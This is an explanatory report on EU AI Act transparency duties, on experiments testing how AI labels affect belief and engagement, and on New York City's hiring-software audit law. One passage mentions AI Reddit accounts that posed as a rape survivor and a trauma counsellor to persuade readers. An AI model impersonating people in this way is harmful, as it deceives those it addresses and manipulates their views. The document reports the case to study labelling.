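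A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough to inform people that they are interacting with AI, and neither is a vague notice such as "this system uses LLMs". An AI agent that contacts people has to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It covers a coding assistant for professional developers, but a company can't claim it on the grounds that everybody knows chatbots exist. The exception is even harder to claim if children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to use the system.

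Article 50's disclosure duty helps when a customer support agent has a human name and personality that make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI, because the customer shouldn't have to ask. The duty does little about someone who secretly runs AI accounts on a forum.

### What providers have to mark, and since when

The marking duty applies to narrow tools such as voice cloners as well as to general chatbots. It doesn't apply to spell-checking, format conversion or minor cropping. The guidelines also exclude source code, single words, image captions, and data exchanged only between machines. Nor does the duty cover systems that only rearrange existing material, such as programs that compile music playlists.

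Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers whose generative systems were already on the EU market before that date until 2 December to start marking their output, but did not postpone their other duties. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) notes that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer qualified for this extension. Systems launched from 2 August onwards had to mark their output from the first day.

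Nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August 2026. A text or picture from October 2026 may also legally lack a mark if an older system generated it.

### Deepfakes, news and the editor's exception

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The creator's intentions don't matter, and the content doesn't have to be photorealistic. A digitally rejuvenated actor can qualify, but a talking animal generally doesn't because nobody would take it for real.

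"Public interest" includes politics, health, consumer safety, the environment, finance, science and culture. It excludes fiction, product descriptions and chatbot answers that only the person who asked will see.

The exception for edited text matters most for readers of news. An article written entirely by AI needs no label if a person has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant competence, a spell-check or quick sign-off isn't enough, and a substantive AI edit after the review cancels the exception.

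Readers see only the published article, so they can't tell whether anyone reviewed it. Media companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must identify who is responsible and describe the staff and procedures involved, but they don't have to document the review of each text. An authority could inspect those procedures.

Suppose a local news site publishes an AI-written report about a flood, with a realistic AI-generated picture of the town's main street under water. The picture needs a label, even if an editor approves it, because it shows a real place and looks authentic. The report needs no label if an editor has properly reviewed it. A reader who sees the label under the picture could easily assume that a person wrote the report.

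Social media platforms have few duties under these rules. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines generally didn't treat companies that just host or pass on other people's content as deployers. The largest platforms have separate obligations under the Digital Services Act. The Code of Practice only encourages platforms to preserve provenance metadata, which all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test had removed.

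### Two layers of marking

Article 50 doesn't name any particular technology. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 supplies the technical detail. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 companies, researchers and other organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

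The drafters concluded that no single kind of mark is good enough for most content, so the code normally requires two.

| Content | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes, unless the text is very short |
| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Plain text of fewer than 200 tokens | No | No |

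Plain text in a chat or on a website can't carry metadata, which leaves only the watermark. A company may also store fingerprints or copies of its output, but these aren't enough without the marks. AI built into a closed physical product needs only one layer of marking if nobody can extract the output.

The drafters judged that watermarks can reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at the limit of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. In the simplified calculation for Claude's watermark, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch just over half of marked texts with 150 freely chosen words. Real watermarks do better, but SynthID-Text's detector still missed some marked texts of 400 tokens in Google's tests.

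Much of what people read online is shorter than 150 words. The Amazon reviews that Jabarian and Imas used averaged 80 words, so a company could generate such reviews with a signatory's chatbot and leave no watermark. The drafters expect to lower the limit as methods improve.

### Robustness on paper

Signatories promise marks and detectors that still work after typical processing. For pictures, this includes printing and scanning, or filming a screen. For text, it includes replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back.

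Text watermarks fall far short of this standard. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests, ordinary paraphrasing software usually removed the SynthID-Text watermark. Under the code, watermarks need to be robust only as far as technically feasible, so a company using them could probably still comply.

Signatories also have to test their marks against deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content, but they choose which attacks are plausible. Until regulators accept common benchmarks, companies measure their marks with their own tests. A national authority can ask for the documentation and access to the system, but without an agreed test or a maximum error rate, it will have difficulty showing that a poor watermark breaks the rules.

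### Who may use the detectors

Every signatory must provide a free way to detect its own marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups can always make unlimited requests for free.

The public should also have access to the detector if the content may reach the public, but there is a large exception for watermarks in plain text. Because these watermarks are less reliable, a company may restrict their detector to verified experts with a legitimate need. The code calls this restriction temporary but sets no end date. Anthropic's restricted detector for Claude's text is therefore consistent with the code.

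The restriction has a sensible purpose, since an unreliable result can harm someone accused of using AI. The code also requires detectors to offer a signed copy of each result, with the time and a hash of the content. An accused student without access to the detector could ask the university for that copy and at least confirm which text the detector had tested.

Signatories also have to delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, and they have to state whether the result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. If a company replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. A company that closes down has to hand its own detector to the authorities.

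### One question to many companies

Even free detectors are of limited use if people don't know which one to use. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of 100 companies that all run the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with their own key. Someone who wanted to check a suspicious post would have to try 100 detectors.

The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to address this. They can agree on a standard way to query the right detector and return its answer. They can also put a public "signpost" in the content, which anyone's software can read to find out which company's detector to use. The signpost doesn't contain the watermark's secret. Alternatively, a group of companies can run a shared detector or find another solution that works equally well.

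A signpost would be easy to check, but people who forge or remove marks could target it too. Any of these solutions would mainly help with ordinary content from companies that follow the rules, where people now have to guess needlessly which detector to use.

### The label people are meant to see

Deployers may use a free EU icon or an equivalent label with the capital letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a third leaves room for further information. The Commission tested designs with people in several member states and found that the versions with a word were easier to notice and understand.

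People have to be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. The notice YouTube put in an expandable description of The Washington Post's fake video would not meet this requirement. A video should show the label at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people often join late or see only a clip. Audio needs a spoken notice, or a recognisable sound if the company explains it to listeners. For text, the label can go near the headline.

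The rules allow more freedom in how deepfakes are disclosed in works of art. The disclosure can appear in a film's credits, or in the leaflet or on the ticket for an exhibition.

### What had changed by December

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's later list has 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, with some names on both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Amazon, DeepSeek and ElevenLabs, the company whose service cloned President Biden's voice, aren't on the list. Signing is voluntary, so their absence doesn't mean they break the law.

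Signing doesn't show that a company's marks work either. Claude and Gemini both mark their text. CEPA, a think tank, reported after the rules took effect that OpenAI was still testing watermarks for ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT's text remained unmarked after 2 December, OpenAI would need another way to comply with the law.

By then, members of the public could check images, video and audio for SynthID on Google's website, and images and audio with OpenAI's tool. They could also read any surviving Content Credentials with free software. They had far fewer ways to check text. On the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported for EUobserver in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at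 OpenAI, told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

There is little evidence yet on how many deployers label the content they are required to label. Resemble AI's count of undisclosed AI advertisements is a vendor's figure, and it doesn't measure violations of Article 50, because an advertisement with an AI-generated background may not be a deepfake and its text may be an ordinary product description.

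### The critics and the drafters

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, published on the news site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that the Act targets a threat that never really materialised, and that the burden falls mostly on people who use AI properly. He also thinks Anthropic's watermark goes further than the law requires, though he finds the company's reasons more understandable than some critics do.

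The mismatch between the marking and labelling rules supports part of Stan's (2026) argument in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. He points out that Claude can mark text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. Marking proofread text is a smaller problem than it sounds, because light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for a detector to find the watermark in most short texts. The editor's exception is what allows the unlabelled article. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, similarly objects that text watermarks cover too much and also too little, since heavy rewriting or translation can remove them.

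The code's drafters concede that no single mark is sufficient, that watermarks are less reliable in text, and that nobody can guarantee what users do with the content afterwards. They respond by combining methods, limiting access to the weakest detectors, and letting companies switch to better techniques when they can prove that these work. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. The drafters also state that a label is meant to show where content came from, not whether to trust it.

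The code's drafters disagree with Masnick about the threat. The code cites fraud, impersonation and misinformation on a large scale as reasons for marking. The drafters have the better case on sound and pictures. The fake Biden call and the picture of Senator McConnell deceived or could have deceived many people, and both were made with the kind of commercial tool that a marking duty can cover. SynthID exposed the McConnell picture. Voters who answered the Biden call couldn't have checked for a watermark while listening, but investigators could have checked for one afterwards.

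Masnick's objection is much stronger for text. A text watermark is easy to lose, most readers can't check it, and an honest user has more reason to worry about a positive result than a propagandist who paraphrases everything. Marking text has so far given ordinary readers very little, though it may still be worthwhile for researchers estimating how much text comes from AI.

### California, China and South Korea

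Other governments have divided these duties differently. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detectors and embed information about the origin of images, video and audio, but not text, according to CEPA. Excluding text avoids the least reliable kind of watermark but leaves AI writing unmarked. China requires visible labels and hidden marks, including for text. It also requires platforms to check uploads for them, a step that Article 50 largely leaves to other laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to label its output, with a clearer notice for realistic images, sound and video. Unlike the EU's deepfake rules, the Korean duty applies to companies that supply AI products and services, not to people who only use them to make a video.

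## What labels do to trust and behaviour

Marking and labelling laws assume that people will notice a label and use the information. Researchers have tested this mostly in online experiments that randomly assign participants to see the same content with or without a label. Labels usually make people believe a picture or news report somewhat less, even when it is accurate. They have much less effect on how much an argument persuades people, or on whether people say they would share a post.

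### One message, three authors

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether labels make AI-written messages less persuasive. In July 2024 they recruited Americans through Prolific, 1,601 of whom passed an attention check. Each participant read one message by OpenAI's GPT-4o on one of four issues: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm views, because a label can only reduce a message's effect if the message persuades some people. They also corrected the messages' factual errors by hand.

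Three groups read the same message about a policy. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated it, another read that a policy expert had written it, and the third saw no author. All three rated their views on the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and the message moved their views by an average of 9.74 points.

| Comparison | Difference in attitude change, in points | Plausible range (95%) |
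|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against human label, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to +0.10 |

The first row is closest to what a labelling law would do, since human writing would normally stay unlabelled. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, the label would have reduced the message's effect of nearly 10 points by less than 2. The last row is more consistent with a penalty, because people who accepted that an AI had written the message may have been persuaded slightly less than people who accepted that an expert had. Among older participants, the AI label reduced the message's effect by about 3 points compared with the human label.

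The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they felt in their opinion, or whether they would share it. In the group told that an AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed it, and in the group told that a person did, 89.3% believed it, so overlooked labels don't explain the result. Among those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

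Two features of the experiment may have kept the label from weakening the AI's message. The label "Expert AI model" is more flattering than the plain "AI-generated" that most platforms and lawmakers have in mind. The messages also relied on facts and reasoning, as Gallegos and colleagues had instructed. They think labels could matter more when an AI imitates a personal appeal. The Reddit accounts that posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor did this. Such a story carries weight only if somebody lived through it, so a label would probably have made it much less persuasive.

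Some other experiments have found that even factual messages are less persuasive when people think they come from AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. In another study in the review, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and fell more among those who thought they were talking to a human.

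Across many settings, though, AI and human communicators differ little on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI did as well as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, and worse only at changing what participants said they intended to do. I therefore expect a label to make some messages less persuasive, but rarely to remove most of their persuasive effect.

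### Labels on misleading pictures

Pictures gave a different result. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and the others had one of several labels in a small banner under the picture. Participants first answered whether they would share or like the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the claim that the picture seemed to support.

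Every label lowered belief. The researchers measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The last column of the table converts this into the number of people, out of 100 who saw no label, who would believe the claim less than the average person who saw a label. If a label had no effect, the number would be 50. The numbers are approximate because the calculation assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

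| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 | 44 |
| "False" | −0.23 | 41 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | 39 |
| Altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 | 39 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead people | −0.34 | 37 |

These shifts are modest, given that the label states outright that the picture is artificial. The beliefs of warned and unwarned viewers still overlapped heavily, so a label evidently doesn't undo a fake picture's effect on what people think happened.

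The plain "AI-generated" label had even less effect on what people said they would do, with no measurable change in their willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. In October, the three labels that didn't mention AI ("Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False") made people less willing to share or like it. People share posts because they are funny or striking as well as because they believe them, and learning that a post is AI-generated gives them no reason not to share it.

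The wording also affected what people learned. As Wittenberg and colleagues expected, participants found "AI-generated" more helpful than "False" or "Misleading" for understanding how the picture was made. But they also reported that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even though "AI-generated" doesn't indicate that. Anyone who guessed from that label that a picture was misleading was right, because every picture in the experiments was, but the same guess would be wrong about an honest AI-generated illustration.

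### Why an argument differs from a photograph

The two results probably differ because arguments and photographs persuade in different ways. A reader can weigh the case for paying college athletes without knowing who made it, because the facts and reasoning are all in the text. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera was there. Once viewers learn that AI made it, the picture gives them no reason to think the street flooded.

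Neither team tested this explanation directly, and the experiments differ in other ways, including the wording of the labels and how much the public knew about AI at the time. But the results of a British experiment using a news article, which is partly a report and partly an argument, fit the explanation fairly well.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The participants came from a panel that recruits people from randomly chosen addresses, so they represent the country better than website volunteers would.

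The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. People who saw the label were also less interested in learning more about basic income. Their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation didn't change. Readers seem to have trusted the article a little less but still judged the policy on its merits.

It made no difference whether the article argued for basic income or presented both sides. But the accuracy penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and how news organisations use it. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. When they ran the survey in mid-2024, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity causes part of the penalty, the penalty may already be smaller.

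### True content loses credibility too

A label that lowers trust in true and false content alike doesn't help people tell them apart. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story without human help. Helberger and her colleagues warned about this same misunderstanding. Because of it, a newsroom that discloses a small use of AI may lose as much trust as one that discloses a large use.

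In a Chinese experiment, AI labels made people worse at distinguishing true posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate eight posts about food and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-4 wrote four of the posts from accurate articles and four from debunked rumours. They randomly assigned posts to carry a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

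The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Without the label, participants rated true posts roughly 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they could no longer tell the two apart, rating false posts about 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people in China tend to see machines as objective, so the notice could make a false claim that sounds factual more believable, while depriving a true explanation of a human expert's authority. They didn't test this. The notice lowered trust in true posts more among people with more negative attitudes to AI. It also raised their trust in false claims less, but only for posts about food, not disease.

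A simpler possible explanation is that the notice only made participants less sure of their judgement. The researchers had picked false posts that people found unconvincing in a trial run and true posts that they found convincing, so doubt would move ratings of both towards the middle of the scale and produce much of the pattern. The experiment used only eight posts, and more than half of the participants were in their twenties. The American and German experiments with false pictures found that labels lowered belief, so nobody should design a label around the Chinese result until someone has repeated it with more posts.

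### What happens to content without a label

Platforms label only some AI content, and people might take the rest to be real. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers believe the false headlines without one slightly more. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) tested whether the same happens with AI pictures.

In April 2025, researchers showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six of the pictures were real news photographs. AI had created or altered the other six, which had all circulated online. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants answered whether the event in each picture had really taken place, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

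Both labels lowered the rating of a labelled picture by about 0.09, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. The effects may have been similar because people could also read in the small print under "Misleading" that AI had generated the picture. People who saw labels on other pictures rated unlabelled ones 0.019 higher, an increase about a fifth the size of the drop for labelled pictures.

The gain in trust is harmful only if it goes to fakes, because it is good for people to trust real photographs more. Unlabelled real photographs gained 0.024, which is statistically significant, while unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which could be chance. The difference between the two gains could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of picture benefits more.

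A rough calculation shows how much labelling it would take to outweigh the harm. Suppose that a platform labels a share c of its AI pictures, that each of these loses 0.091, and that each of the others gains 0.019. The two effects cancel out when

c × 0.091 = (1 − c) × 0.019

which gives a share of about 17%. With a gain of 0.011, the share is about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's test images in March 2026, close to the point where labels might do as much harm as good, while the other platforms did much better. The size of the gain probably also depends on how many labels people see. In the experiment, half of the AI pictures had one.

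The average also doesn't show which pictures lack a label. People who want to deceive have the most reason to remove a watermark or signed record, so the most harmful fakes are the most likely to benefit from any extra trust in unlabelled pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention a possible remedy from fact-checking research, where a "Verified" label on true headlines cancelled the unwanted effect. The equivalent here would be a "human-made" label, which platforms could base on signed photographs if these were more common.

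### Noticing the label

A label can't affect people who don't take it in. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read a real article from The Conversation, a news site where academics write, about protests in California. The article appeared with either the original agency photograph or a closely matching image generated by DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line of text under the picture, either the photographer's credit or the words "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)".

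| Picture | Said afterwards that it was AI | Asked for the site's newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the people who were shown the AI label later said that the picture wasn't AI. They had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they weren't rushing. The label was a caption, which readers often skip, and the question came after they had moved on. Almost everyone accepted the label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where it introduced the message as the work of an AI. Estimates from experiments with prominent labels are therefore likely to be too high for ordinary web pages.

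Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants also said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, even though they saw only one post. More people would miss it in a feed with hundreds of posts. A screen that covers the picture until the viewer clicks would be hard to overlook, but it would quickly become tiresome if platforms used it for every AI-made image, including harmless ones such as birthday cards.

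Neither the AI picture nor the label had a significant effect on how many people asked for the newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for it than those who thought it was real, and they rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy. This was true even when the photograph was genuine.

The experiment randomly assigned which picture people saw but not what they believed about it, so we can't conclude that suspicion of AI loses a news outlet a tenth of its potential readers. People who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a photograph fake and less likely to want a newsletter, in which case their distrust would explain both. Adena and colleagues tried to address this by using only the differences in belief that the random assignment had produced. In that analysis, believing that a picture was AI-generated lowered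 people's opinion of the site. The estimated effect on newsletter requests was also negative, but too imprecise to rely on.

If the effect on reputation is real, labels on AI pictures can't protect honest outlets from it, because more than 40% of readers took the genuine photograph for AI. Crediting the photographer reduced that share by only about 4 percentage points.

A label can also make people suspicious of things it doesn't cover. One participant read the caption under the AI picture and concluded, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." The EU's rules treat pictures and articles differently, so readers there who see a labelled picture could wrongly assume that the article is AI-generated too, or wrongly assume that it isn't.

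### Likes and clicks outside the laboratory

Most of these results come from people who saw one or a few items in a single sitting and then gave their opinions. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the labels' effect on belief lasted through a short distraction, but they did not follow participants for a week. They also cite earlier research suggesting that labels lose some of their effect when people see them repeatedly. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, when AI labels were new to nearly everyone. Platform data can show what people do outside surveys.

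The largest such study, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), compared how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure of AI content mandatory. It covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. The loss was 7% to 8% of likes and about 7% of overall engagement, according to Science Says' summary for marketers, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. The Journal of Consumer Research later published the study, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*.

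Creators choose which posts to make with AI and which to label, so the labelled posts may have differed in other ways. But the researchers also ran eight experiments that randomly assigned who saw a disclosure, and engagement was lower among people who saw one. Together, these results are the most convincing evidence that labels change behaviour, though the change is small, with a post that would have had 1,000 likes getting about 925 when labelled.

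Carney and colleagues traced the loss to the relationship between creators and their followers, not to doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI. Participants thought creators who used AI had put in about 16% less effort, and felt about 15% less connected to them. The penalty disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to take skill, such as Photoshop's neural filters.

This may also explain why surveys often find no effect on engagement. Wittenberg and colleagues showed people a single post from a stranger, so there was no bond to weaken. An experiment of that size could also miss a drop of 7%. Sherlock Communications describes a study of 911 people presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. In that study, labels helped participants recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share.

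Smaller experiments suggest that the penalty depends on how much the AI did. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, in which people looked at Instagram profiles with different labels. Engagement fell most for posts labelled "AI-generated" and less for those labelled "AI-enhanced", and it fell more for emotional content than for factual content. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* presents this as a dilemma for organisations, because the public expects them to be open about using AI but engages less when they are.

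Vague labels may be worse than clear labels or none. In a study of 760 people, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous labels made participants more inclined to avoid the content than either alternative did, because the conflicting information made them uncomfortable.

People also react differently once they are used to dealing with AI. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a field experiment with 1.8 million consumers who saw advertising by virtual influencers, which are computer-generated personalities. Disclosing that an influencer was AI reduced clicks and video views overall. But among consumers who had dealt with virtual influencers before, very realistic ones that were disclosed as AI got more engagement than less lifelike ones. If familiarity has this effect more widely, the penalties for disclosure measured when labels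 were new will be larger than future ones.

In Huang and Wang's meta-analysis, AI communicators influenced actual behaviour more than humans did when they only presented information, as a newsreader does, but they had no such advantage in live chats. Results for newscasts or advertisements may therefore not apply to a customer service bot that identifies itself as AI.

### The price of honesty

People who disclose that they used AI can lose others' respect as well as likes. In Molnar and Zhu's experiment with personal messages, senders who disclosed their AI use were judged less favourably than those who didn't mention it.

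In creative writing, Raj, Berg and Seamans similarly found a persistent bias against work whose author disclosed using AI, according to a summary by Prolific, the recruitment website. The *Online Appendix* to their paper lists sixteen experiments, in which they looked for conditions that would strengthen or weaken the effect. The bias doesn't have to reflect the quality of the text, since the trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study often preferred excerpts by fine-tuned AI models to those by human writers.

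Losing likes for labelling posts gives people a reason to hide their AI use. If an honest label reduced a creator's likes by 7.5%, and a platform's penalty for hiding AI use halved them, a creator who cared only about likes would do better to label their posts only if the risk of being caught were above 15%. Instagram's new penalty works on this principle.

Disclosure would harm creators less if it were more detailed. A creator who explains what the AI did and what they did themselves gives followers a better basis for judging effort than a bare "AI-generated" label does. But such explanations are easy to abuse, since anyone can claim to have spent hours on a picture that took a minute, and followers usually can't check.

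### Labels that inform without protecting

Experiments with arguments suggest that labels are unlikely to stop AI from persuading people. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief by the team behind the main experiment, recommends further measures such as media education and limiting how widely platforms spread AI content. When fact-checkers have found a picture misleading, a warning that it is misleading works better than a label that only mentions AI. Platforms can apply such warnings to a small number of harmful posts and leave harmless AI content alone.

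It isn't obvious that labels should make arguments less persuasive. An AI that uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory helps them, and a label that made it less persuasive would do harm. A false argument is no better when a person writes it. Readers mainly need to know whether an argument's facts are right, and an AI label doesn't show that.

Knowing the source matters more when people would otherwise take the content as someone's experience or as proof that something happened. With a label, viewers know not to use a picture of a flood as evidence, and readers of a survivor's story know that there may be no survivor. Knowing the source also matters when people judge how many others hold a view. If an operator posts 1,000 AI-generated comments in favour of a new law, each argument may be as convincing with a label as without one, but readers of the labelled comments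 would know that they didn't come from 1,000 citizens. The experiments measured how a single message changes opinions, so they couldn't detect this benefit.

Three quarters of Americans also told Pew that they want to know whether AI made what they see. Some may prefer to read human writers or follow artists who draw by hand, and a label lets them do so even if it changes nobody's opinion of the content. When likes fell on TikTok, followers who value a creator's effort were acting on information they cared about, so for this purpose the fall does not mean the policy failed.

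## Decisions made with AI: hiring in New York City

Rejected job applicants only find out that software scored them if somebody tells them. Detectors, watermarks and content labels can't help. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell them, and it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). After several years, very few applicants seem to have learned anything because of the law.

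### What employers have to do

The law applies to software based on AI or statistics that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- An independent auditor must test the software every year for differences between sexes, races and ethnic groups.
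- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the software, and which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses.

An employer that breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced them since July 2023. Employers must give the notice at least 10 business days before they use the software, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

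Applicants can easily miss the notice, because the city's rules let an employer put it on the careers page instead of sending it to each person. The rules also don't require the employer to offer a different selection process to applicants who request one, although DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by making that request.

The audit compares how often the software selects people from each group:

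impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though this is only a rule of thumb. For software that scores candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

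Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without violating this law, although the figure might help someone sue for discrimination.

The ratio can also be misleading when applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose that 40 more women applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that 10 of them advanced. The true rate for women would be 50 out of 140, or 36%, and their impact ratio would be 0.71 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below the threshold. Some audits also relied on test data rather than data from the software's actual use in hiring.

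Even a flawless audit describes only groups. Applicants who read it learn neither their own score nor whether it cost them the job.

### What searchers found

Several months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audits and notices. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, adds in *New Research* that only 267 of these employers had jobs open in the city at the time. Of those, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 12 (about 4%) had posted a notice.

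The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then asked the employers to correct any mistakes. Some audits were in page footers, drop-down menus or downloadable files. Most students found the search slow and frustrating, even though they knew what to look for.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and, by early November 2024, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. The gap doesn't show how many employers broke the law, since some tracking software doesn't score people and some of these companies may not hire in New York.

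DCWP kept no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. An applicant who became suspicious months after being rejected might therefore be unable to find the audit that was current at the time.

### Why silence proves so little

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

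Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 30% and a written test 30%. Because the score counts for more than either of the others, the employer needs an audit and must notify applicants. If the employer weights all three equally, it doesn't have to notify them. The change may hardly affect applicants' chances, and they can't see the weights.

In practice, a recruiter may be told to consider everything equally but open only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 500. The score then effectively decides the outcome for the other 450 applicants. The employer could still describe the score as one aid among several, and an outsider would have to watch the recruiter work to learn otherwise.

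Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as "unfettered discretion". They must follow the legal definition, but nobody else routinely checks how they apply it.

Wright and colleagues call the missing audits "null compliance" instead of violations because outsiders cannot tell why an audit is missing. The employer might not use automated hiring software, or might not rely on it enough for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody found it, or be breaking the law.

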